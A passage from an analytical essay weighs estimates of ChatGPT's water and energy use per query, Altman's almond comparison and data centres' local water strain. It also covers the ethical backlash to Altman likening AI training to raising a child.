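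Google's estimate for the median Gemini prompt, 0.26 mL or about five drops, is close to Altman's. Elsworth and colleagues multiplied the energy the computers use for that prompt by the average water use of Google's data centres, 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour. The estimate covers only the fresh water that evaporates on site.

Li and colleagues, a team led from the University of California, Riverside, also counted the water used at power stations. Their formula is:

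water = server energy × on-site water rate + total energy × power-station water rate

They assumed 4 Wh of server energy for a medium-length request to GPT-3. At the average rates for Microsoft's American data centres, the sum is:

4 Wh × 0.55 L/kWh + 4.68 Wh × 3.14 L/kWh = 2.2 mL + 14.7 mL = 16.9 mL

Water use per response ranged from 7 mL in Ireland to 47.5 mL in Washington State, which is the basis for the estimate that 10 to 50 responses use a 500 mL bottle of water. On average in the United States, power stations consumed 87% of the water.

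The same formula gives about 1.2 mL for Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh, or 1.6 mL with a higher estimate of American power stations' water use that Li and colleagues also cite. Most of the gap between these results and 16.9 mL comes from the assumption of 4 Wh per answer, which now looks far too high for a short answer.

In September 2024, the Washington Post, working with Shaolei Ren of the Riverside team, reported that GPT-4 consumed 519 mL of water to write a 100-word email. That is about one bottle for a single email, compared with the earlier estimate of one bottle for 10 to 50 responses. Other outlets, including Fortune (2024), repeated the figure. It is based on an estimate that the email took 140 Wh, 35 times as much energy as Ren's team had assumed for GPT-3.

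Ren did not publish the calculation, but Masley, a blogger who argues that people worry too much about chatbots' water use, offers a plausible reconstruction in *I might have found the specific way*. He thinks Ren started with about 5 Wh for an email written by Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, and multiplied that by 26 because GPT-4 was rumoured to have 1.8 trillion parameters.

But according to the same rumours, GPT-4 used only about 280 billion parameters at a time, which would make the result six times too high. The starting figure also came from a research set-up that was much less efficient than a commercial service. After including two smaller errors, Masley estimates that the result was 54 to 270 times too high, which leaves 0.5 to 2.6 Wh for the email. At the rates of water use behind the original figure, that is roughly 2 to 10 mL of water.

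In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Masley said that Ren no longer stands by the bottle figure for current models, and put their water use at about a thirtieth of that amount. Marketplace still repeated the figure in October 2026, in the headline of *A simple AI query uses a bottle of water* (2026), which described the water as used "just to keep the servers cool". Even the 2024 estimate attributed most of the water to power stations.

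| Estimate | Water per answer | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Google's median Gemini prompt | 0.26 mL | On-site cooling |
| Altman's average ChatGPT query | 0.32 mL | Not stated |
| Altman's 0.34 Wh at average American rates | 1.2 mL | On-site cooling and power stations |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-3 | 16.9 mL | On-site cooling and power stations |
| Mistral, a 400-token answer | 45 mL | Direct and indirect use |
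| Washington Post, a GPT-4 email | 519 mL | On-site cooling and power stations |
| The claim Altman rejected | 64,000 mL | Unknown |

The French developer Mistral reported the 45 mL figure for its chatbot, and *Expert Assessment* (2025) contrasts it with Google's narrower figure. A 2026 United Nations report estimated that a text prompt uses about 29 mL of water, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Could Use Water Equal To 1.3 Billion People By 2030*.

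Estimates with wide boundaries vary partly because analysts disagree about hydroelectric dams. Water evaporates from the reservoir behind a dam, and an analyst can attribute all of it to electricity, or count only the evaporation the dam added and divide it among electricity, irrigation and other uses. Masanet reports that the first method gives 84 litres per kilowatt-hour for American hydropower and the second gives 4.3. Masley calculates that leaving out reservoir evaporation would cut the 47.5 mL figure for Washington State, which gets most of its electricity from dams, to about 5.5 mL.

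A bottle of water is a reasonable estimate for some heavier uses of AI. Each prompt to Hausfather's coding agent used about 150 Wh, or about 0.55 litres of water at average American rates. It would take more than 100 of those prompts to use 17 gallons.

There seems to be no published source for 17 gallons per query. The number may be a garbled version of one of two other figures. The Indiana Geological and Water Survey's handout *The Real Water Cost of Artificial Intelligence* gives 16.9 fluid ounces, the volume of a standard American water bottle, for one conversation with ChatGPT. Writing gallons instead of ounces would multiply that amount by 128. The other figure is the roughly 17 billion gallons that American data centres used on site in 2023. Neither figure shows where Altman got the number, and he may have been exaggerating. In September 2026 he described the internet claim as equivalent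 to running a shower for six hours, which would use about 700 gallons.

Either version is much easier to dismiss than the Riverside team's 10 to 50 mL, which Altman didn't mention in New Delhi.

### Whether data centres have given up evaporative cooling

Altman said the problem dated from when "we used to do evaporative cooling in data centers", according to TechRadar's transcription. "We" could have meant the industry or only OpenAI.

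The claim is wrong for the industry as a whole. A January 2026 report by Xylem, a water technology company, and the research firm Global Water Intelligence found that 56% of data centres still use evaporative cooling in some form, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes. That figure is a share of buildings, so it doesn't show that 56% of computing depends on evaporation. A site that sprays water on a few hot afternoons may count the same as one whose towers run all year.

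OpenAI has a better case at its own new sites. The closed-loop cooling system at the Abilene complex in Texas needs 8 million gallons of city water for its first fill, about as much as 160 American homes use indoors in a year. Spread over a trillion answers, that fill would add only 0.03 mL to each.

But ChatGPT has also relied heavily on Microsoft's data centres, many of which evaporate water for cooling. Li and colleagues used Microsoft figures from around 2023, which put on-site water use at 1.63 litres per kilowatt-hour in Arizona, 0.95 in Washington State and 0.14 in Iowa and Virginia. Microsoft has since adopted closed-loop cooling for new AI sites, and its chief executive says each uses about as much water in a year as a restaurant (Uko, 2026, *Microsoft CEO says new AI data centers use as little water annually*). Critics reply that this doesn't affect the company's more than 500 existing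 data centres. OpenAI doesn't appear to publish which data centres handle ChatGPT queries, so outsiders can't work out how many queries still go to sites with cooling towers.

Altman's own figures weaken his claim. Dividing 0.32 mL by 0.34 Wh gives about 0.95 litres per kilowatt-hour. If that is on-site water, then in June 2025, eight months before the interview, ChatGPT's data centres were evaporating nearly as much water per unit of energy as Google's. If it is all water used at power stations, generating the electricity took less water than at any of the 17 locations Li and colleagues list, where the lowest figure is 1.29 litres per kilowatt-hour, in Texas. The first explanation seems more likely. OpenAI may have since moved much of its work to sites that use less water, but it hasn't published a new figure.

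### Thirty-eight thousand queries and an almond

In September 2026, Altman said on the Sources podcast that 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as producing one California almond, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water*. He said he was quoting from memory and might be wrong, but described the figure as "total true water accounting, not just what's running in one data center".

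The number matches the one he published in 2025:

38,000 × 0.32 mL ≈ 12 litres

A common estimate for the full water footprint of a California almond is 12 litres. Tom's Guide's *Should you feel guilty using ChatGPT?* concluded that Altman had contradicted himself, but only because its main calculation used a smaller figure of 1.1 gallons (4.2 litres) per almond.

His description of the figure is much harder to defend. The 12 litres includes rain that falls on the orchard and the water needed to dilute pollution from growing the crop. Irrigation accounts for only about 1.7 gallons (6.4 litres), according to the Almond Board of California's *Water Footprint + Almonds* (2018). ChatGPT's 0.32 mL is too little to include the water used for both cooling and power stations at ordinary American rates. Altman therefore seems to have counted all the water for the almond but only part of it for ChatGPT.

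| Water counted for each query | Queries per almond, full footprint | Queries per almond, irrigation only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 mL (Altman) | 38,000 | 20,000 |
| 1.2 mL (Altman's energy figure, with power stations) | 10,000 | 5,300 |
| 16.9 mL (Li and colleagues, GPT-3) | 710 | 380 |
| 29 mL (the UN report) | 410 | 220 |

The fairest comparison is probably 5,300 queries per almond, since rain would fall on the land even without the almond trees. Media Bias Fact Check's *Does one California almond use as much water as 38,000 ChatGPT queries?* summarises a fact check that rated Altman's claim "mostly false" and suggested 1,000 to 10,000 queries. In CalMatters' *Is Sam Altman right that almonds use more water than ChatGPT queries?* (2026), Ren and the water researcher Michael Kiparsky said there was too little public data to check the claim.

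Still, even in the least favourable row, one almond takes as much water as hundreds of queries. Giving up short chatbot questions will therefore save very little water.

On the same podcast, Altman said that a very large modern data centre uses as much water as an office building. That is plausible for a site with dry coolers, where people are among the main users of water, but far from true of large sites with cooling towers.

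### Small per query, large in one town

When Altman published his figure for water use per query, PC Gamer calculated that a billion ChatGPT queries a day would use 85,000 gallons. *Position* (2026), a paper on the footprint of open-source AI, reports that Google's data centre in Council Bluffs, Iowa, consumed about 1.3 billion gallons of drinking water in 2024. That is 3.6 million gallons a day, or 42 times as much as the billion queries would use.

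The two figures are compatible because a data centre handles an enormous amount of work in one place, and most of Google's work isn't answering chatbot questions. A 100 MW data centre that only produced short chatbot answers could give about 7 billion a day at 0.34 Wh each. At 0.32 mL per answer, it would consume 600,000 gallons a day from the local supply.

Council Bluffs is on the Missouri River, so it has more water than most places. In Newton County, Georgia, the developers of a proposed data centre asked for 6 million gallons of water a day, which could have used up the county's entire surplus. "We just don't have the water", a representative of the water authority said, according to Han and colleagues.

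Data centres can strain water systems even when their share of annual use is small. Han and colleagues project that they will account for only 0.6 to 1.1% of the water that American public systems withdraw in 2030 if their water use per unit of computing stays at the 2024 level. But cooling towers and sprays use the most water on the hottest days, when households and gardens also need more. A data centre's use on its peak day is often six times its daily average, and sometimes more than ten times. Water companies have to build pipes and treatment plants to meet that peak, even if the site uses little water the rest of the year.

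Many towns have little spare water capacity. A 100 MW data centre with evaporative cooling generally needs 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons of water on its peak day, and possibly more than 5 million in a hot climate. In 2006, the year of the latest national survey, the average American water system serving 10,000 to 50,000 people had only 0.84 million gallons a day of spare treatment capacity. In one Wisconsin town, a developer's request for 1.2 million gallons a day led to upgrades that cost the developer over $100 million.

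Data centres also evaporate about 75% of the water they withdraw, while other users of public systems consume about 12% and send most of the rest to wastewater treatment plants. Data centres mostly use treated drinking water, whereas an almond orchard usually draws untreated water from canals or wells, so saving an almond's worth of irrigation in the Central Valley doesn't help a town whose drinking water plant is at capacity.

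A dry district can avoid most of this by requiring dry cooling, but dry cooling uses more electricity on the same hot afternoons. Elsworth and colleagues report that Google now plans to use air cooling in normal operation at all new data centres where water is scarce.

Local officials also need to know how much water a data centre will use before they approve it. When CalMatters checked the almond claim in September 2026, two California bills were awaiting the governor's signature. One would require operators to report their water sources and use when applying for business permits. The other would require developers to disclose their water plans before a local government could approve a new data centre, and to pay for any upgrades needed to connect it.

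## Why the remark offended people, and what was said in its defence

Most of Altman's critics objected to his describing childhood as training, rather than to his arithmetic. The description seemed to them to treat a person and a chatbot as equals. His defenders can reply that he was comparing two ways of answering a question, as researchers had done before him, and that such a comparison implies nothing about the worth of the people who answer. This works well as a defence of his conclusion about ChatGPT, but less well as a defence of counting the food a person eats over 20 years of growing up as training energy.

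### From a laugh to a backlash

The remark got a laugh at the summit in New Delhi on the Friday. Chief Nerd's clip of it was on X by the Saturday, and by the following Tuesday the remark was international news. Gizmodo reported a more hostile reception online than at the summit, with people calling the comments "dystopian" and "deeply antisocial and antihuman". Gusain (2026), in *AI vs Climate*, reported both outrage and applause, but she describes the applause as being for correcting misinformation and names no one who applauded. As late as July, Afifi-Sabet (2026), in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Sam Altman*, presented the remark as an example of Altman equating human intelligence with machine intelligence.

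The most prominent critic was Sridhar Vembu, co-founder and chief scientist of the Indian software company Zoho, who had attended the summit. In a post on X quoted by The American Bazaar (2026), he rejected the idea of a world where people "equate a piece of technology to a human being". He added that technology should "quietly recede into the background", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Matt Stoller, an American researcher who writes about monopolies, was blunter: "He's saying a really big spreadsheet and a baby are morally equivalent."

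Matteo Wong, a staff writer at The Atlantic, made a longer argument in an essay that also appears as Kritik Bakış's *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity* (2026). Wong reports that Altman said almost the same thing to Forbes India at the same summit, so he had probably thought about the comparison, even if his wording on stage was loose. OpenAI did not respond when Wong asked about it.

Altman has since acknowledged the public's hostility in more general terms. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* reports that in the spring, after a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, he wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified". In August he told Time that "people hate data centers — right now, at least", which Tangermann (2026), in *Data Center Backlash Has Officially Rattled Sam Altman*, took as a sign that the backlash was affecting him. By September he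 was comparing ChatGPT's water use with an almond's, a comparison that gave people no reason to feel insulted.

Many people disliked AI's use of resources before they heard the remark. In a 2025 poll by the AP-NORC Center and the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute, roughly four in ten American adults were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, a larger share than said the same of air travel or meat production. Around the time of the interview, the city council of San Marcos, Texas, rejected a $1.5 billion data centre after protests over electricity and water. People were also worried about their jobs. In a 2025 Pew survey cited by Platformer, a majority of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. All this helps to explain why so few people interpreted Altman's remark charitably, though it isn't evidence of how the remark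 affected public opinion.

### Calling a childhood training

The phrase "train a human" implies that everything that happens to a child is preparation for being useful, especially when Altman includes 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time. People don't usually mind the word when hospitals train nurses or coaches train athletes, because there it refers only to a particular skill.

One Foot Tsunami's *More Robotic Than the Robots* (2026) objected that "training humans" is "rather the point of our existence". Wong wrote that training a human means living a life, which includes struggling, risking failure and sometimes wandering in search of beauty. Religious writers have similar worries about AI in general. Catholic World Report's *The Human Person in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* warns that people may start to understand themselves as machines, and holds that no one can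 reduce a person to "computational efficiency". Three months after the summit, Pope Leo XIV devoted an encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), to safeguarding the human person in the time of AI.

A distinction in Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) makes this objection more precise. Something has a price if an equivalent can replace it, and dignity if nothing can. Kant held that persons have dignity because they can act on moral principles and choose their own ends, so no one may treat a person merely as a means. A client who hires an accountant does use them as a means, but Kant allows this as long as the client also respects the accountant as a person with their own ends.

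Kant classed skill and diligence in work among the things that have a price, which helps Altman's case. One correct answer about phone contracts can replace another, so it isn't degrading to ask which takes less energy to produce. Altman's "fair comparison" between a trained model and a person covers only the energy each uses to produce an answer.

The 20 years of food are harder to defend. Altman counted everything a person eats while growing up as a cost, and the only return he mentioned was that the person gets smart. Friendships, play and the child's enjoyment of being alive had no place in the calculation. Anyone who took it as a full account of why people feed children would be treating the children merely as a means. (Altman has a baby himself, and there is no reason to think that he sees the child this way.)

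Stoller's version goes too far, because comparing the energy needed to train an AI and to raise a human doesn't imply that AIs and humans are equal in other ways, such as moral worth.

Brake makes a more careful criticism in *The Metaphor is the Message*, an essay on how AI executives talk. He grants that nothing Altman said is untrue on its own. He objects that the comparison implies that AI models deserve large investments because people do. He is right that two things could take the same resources to produce without being equally valuable, but Altman did not draw the conclusion about investment in the interview. Brake is describing what listeners might infer, which is a reasonable concern when the speaker's company is raising money. Wong notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of more than $800 billion.

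### People and machines as rivals

Tom's Hardware reported that some people wondered whether Altman wanted resources diverted from human to machine intelligence. He asked for more clean power, which would ease competition for electricity, and did not propose any such diversion.

Altman has, however, described people and machines as competitors before. Platformer quotes a 2015 blog post in which he wrote about superintelligent machines that "if humans are no longer the most-fit species, we may go away". He meant it as a warning, and in the same post he called such machines probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Someone who remembers that post may hear "AI has already caught up" as a remark about competition between people and machines, as well as about electricity.

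The competition for resources is real, but it is between people. Data centres have raised the cost of power in the eastern United States, and the developers of one in Georgia asked for enough water to use up a county's surplus. ChatGPT doesn't get hungry or cold. The electricity it uses benefits the people who ask it questions and the people who own OpenAI, and a household that pays more for power because of a data centre is losing out to them. Talk of humans against machines obscures this, whether it comes from Altman or his critics.

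Landymore makes the argument about priorities most directly. He concedes that raising people in an industrial society takes a lot of energy, but says that at least the water used in farming helps feed people and the fuel keeps them warm. He thinks AI's electricity goes to unreliable answers, imitations of existing art and fake images. He is comparing the best human uses of energy with the worst uses of AI. People also burn fuel on things nobody needs, and ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users presumably get something from it. But Landymore is right that what the energy is used for matters as well as how much is used. If power is short on a freezing night, heating homes should come before answering chatbot queries, however efficient the chatbot is.

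### The missing figures and the missing carbon

Landymore also asks why OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon don't disclose how much energy and water their AI uses and how much it emits, if it is as efficient as Altman claims. The lack of disclosure is weak evidence that AI is inefficient. A company might keep its electricity use secret because competitors could work out from it how much computing power the company has, and when Google published the energy use of a median prompt, the figure was lower than Altman's.

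OpenAI's failure to publish its energy figures is a better criticism of Altman's argument than the objection about dignity, because he called for a fair comparison without giving his own company's figures for one. Outsiders have trouble getting the figures themselves, since non-disclosure agreements typically prevent data-centre employees and business partners from talking, as Gizmodo notes. This criticism is also easier to address, because OpenAI could publish the figures.

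Wong has a different reason for thinking Altman changed the subject. In his view, the real problem with AI is its contribution to climate change. Modern industry, rather than humanity's ancestors, put today's carbon dioxide into the atmosphere, partly with turbines like those at OpenAI's data centres.

A comparison in watt-hours does leave out this difference. Plants took the carbon in a child's breakfast from the air, usually within the past year or two, and the child breathes it back out. The carbon in natural gas had been underground for millions of years. A kilowatt-hour of food therefore adds much less carbon dioxide to the atmosphere than a kilowatt-hour of gas-fired electricity, unless farms and factories burned a lot of fossil fuel to produce the food. In the United States they generally do, so the difference there is smaller than Wong suggests.

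The charge that Altman changed the subject is only partly fair. Wong reports that Altman had just said AI's total energy use was a legitimate concern and called for cleaner power. Wong answers that the AI industry could wait instead of demanding that everyone else build power stations quickly. That is a serious alternative, but the disagreement is then about how fast to build, and comparing AI with people does little to settle it.

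### The case for Altman

People often compare the energy used by different ways of doing a job. Tomlinson and colleagues, who found that AI emits less carbon than human writers, mention two earlier examples. One compared the carbon footprints of walking and driving. The other calculated that an electric milking machine cuts the human effort of milking by a factor of ten but needs extra electricity. Neither comparison is insulting to people who walk or milk cows by hand.

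Critics of AI also compare it with people. The familiar remark that a human brain needs only 20 watts is one such comparison, and hardly anyone finds it degrading, perhaps because it favours the person. Just before objecting that Altman thought to compare chatbots with humans at all, Wong writes that the brain uses significantly less energy than even efficient models do for simple queries. (With Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh per query, and counting only the brain, that is true of questions a person can answer in less than about a minute.) Whether such a comparison is acceptable should not depend on which side it favours.

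Goenka may have brought up the brain before Altman did. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East presents Goenka's question as one about phone battery charges, but The American Bazaar says he asked about Bill Gates's suggestion that the brain's efficiency proves AI can become more efficient too. If Goenka did put it that way, he was asking about the efficiency of both people and machines, and it would have been odd for Altman to leave people out of his answer.

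Wong argues that AI companies either believe their products are comparable to humans or think it is good marketing to say so, and that both possibilities are alarming. But Altman could have been making a narrow point about energy, without taking a view on whether ChatGPT resembles a person in other ways. Wong also points out that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had compared AI training with evolution and human learning a week earlier. That doesn't show the analogy is a sales pitch, since the neuroscientist Zador made a similar comparison with evolution in a 2019 scientific paper.

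The closest precedent for Altman's remark is a study by Tomlinson and colleagues, who were more careful about what to count. They included the writer's own emissions but not those of the writer's parents, and for consistency they left out the engineers who built the AI. Altman included 100 billion ancestors on the human side but didn't mention the engineers.

They also think AI will probably displace people who write and illustrate for a living, which they call "deeply problematic not only to those displaced, but to society at large". They say new jobs might make up for the lost ones, but some could be worse, and give the example of the Kenyan workers who labelled toxic and often disturbing text for an OpenAI contractor. They add that writing may train people for other productive work, and that society could lose this benefit if AI did the writing.

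They recommend that people and AI work together, and they wrote the article that way, editing a chatbot's draft until none of the original was recognisable. They conclude that AI's benefits offset its potential harms, which goes well beyond what a comparison of emissions could show. But they at least discuss the people whose work they are measuring. Altman spoke on stage for about a minute and could not have covered all this, but one sentence about those people might have spared him some of the reaction.

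### A model that needs a thousandth of the energy

Suppose a future model could answer every question as well as a person, using a thousandth of the energy. A person who spends five minutes on a question uses 8.3 Wh, counting the energy used by the whole body, so the model would use 0.0083 Wh, about a fortieth of Altman's figure for ChatGPT.

Giving the model all such questions would save little energy unless the person's laptop were also switched off. Over a working year of 2,000 hours, the person's body uses 200 kWh, and the model would use 0.2 kWh to do the same work. But the person still has to eat when the model takes over. Hard thinking adds only about 1 W, or 2 kWh over the year, so the actual saving is 1.8 kWh, about as much as an electric heater uses in an hour. Switching off the person's 75 W laptop would save another 150 kWh.

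Energy would therefore be a poor reason to take the work away from someone. It is also a very small part of employers' costs. At typical American prices, 100 Wh of electricity, as much as a person's body uses in an hour, costs less than two cents. A company that replaces its accountants with a model will do it to save on wages or to get the work done faster. Some questions should stay with people even if the model is better at them, because a student needs the practice or someone enjoys the work.

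Even if AI models used less energy than people to answer questions, it would not follow that people should raise fewer children. That conclusion assumes that people have children in order to get questions answered, which no parent does. Any conclusion about how much to feed children would need the same assumption, which would absurdly imply that newborns should get less milk because they use energy without answering questions.

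A real version of this experiment has already happened with arithmetic. A solar pocket calculator runs on less than a thousandth of a watt. If a long multiplication takes ten seconds on the calculator and a minute by hand, the person's body uses at least 600,000 times as much energy. Machines did replace the people, then known as computers, who calculated for a living, but nobody concluded that there should be fewer people or that schoolchildren who were slow at multiplication should be fed less.

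Cheap answers could still affect families indirectly by pushing down the wages of people who answer questions for a living. Those people might then be less able to afford children or to feed the ones they have. This is the most serious form of the worry about rivalry, and it is close to what Tomlinson and colleagues say about displaced workers. But the effect depends on what models can do, how much they cost to use and how governments respond. A model that used as much energy as a person could have the same effect if using it cost less than hiring the person.

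Only some of these objections depend on Altman's numbers. Even if a model needed a thousand times as much energy as a person, Vembu would presumably still object to equating the two, and it would still be a mistake to describe a child's food as the energy needed to get smart. Wong's claim that the brain uses less energy on simple queries does depend on the numbers. The worry about electricity bills depends on AI's total energy use, which could keep rising even if Altman is right about each answer. Landymore's complaint about secrecy would remain until OpenAI published its figures, whether or not Altman is right.
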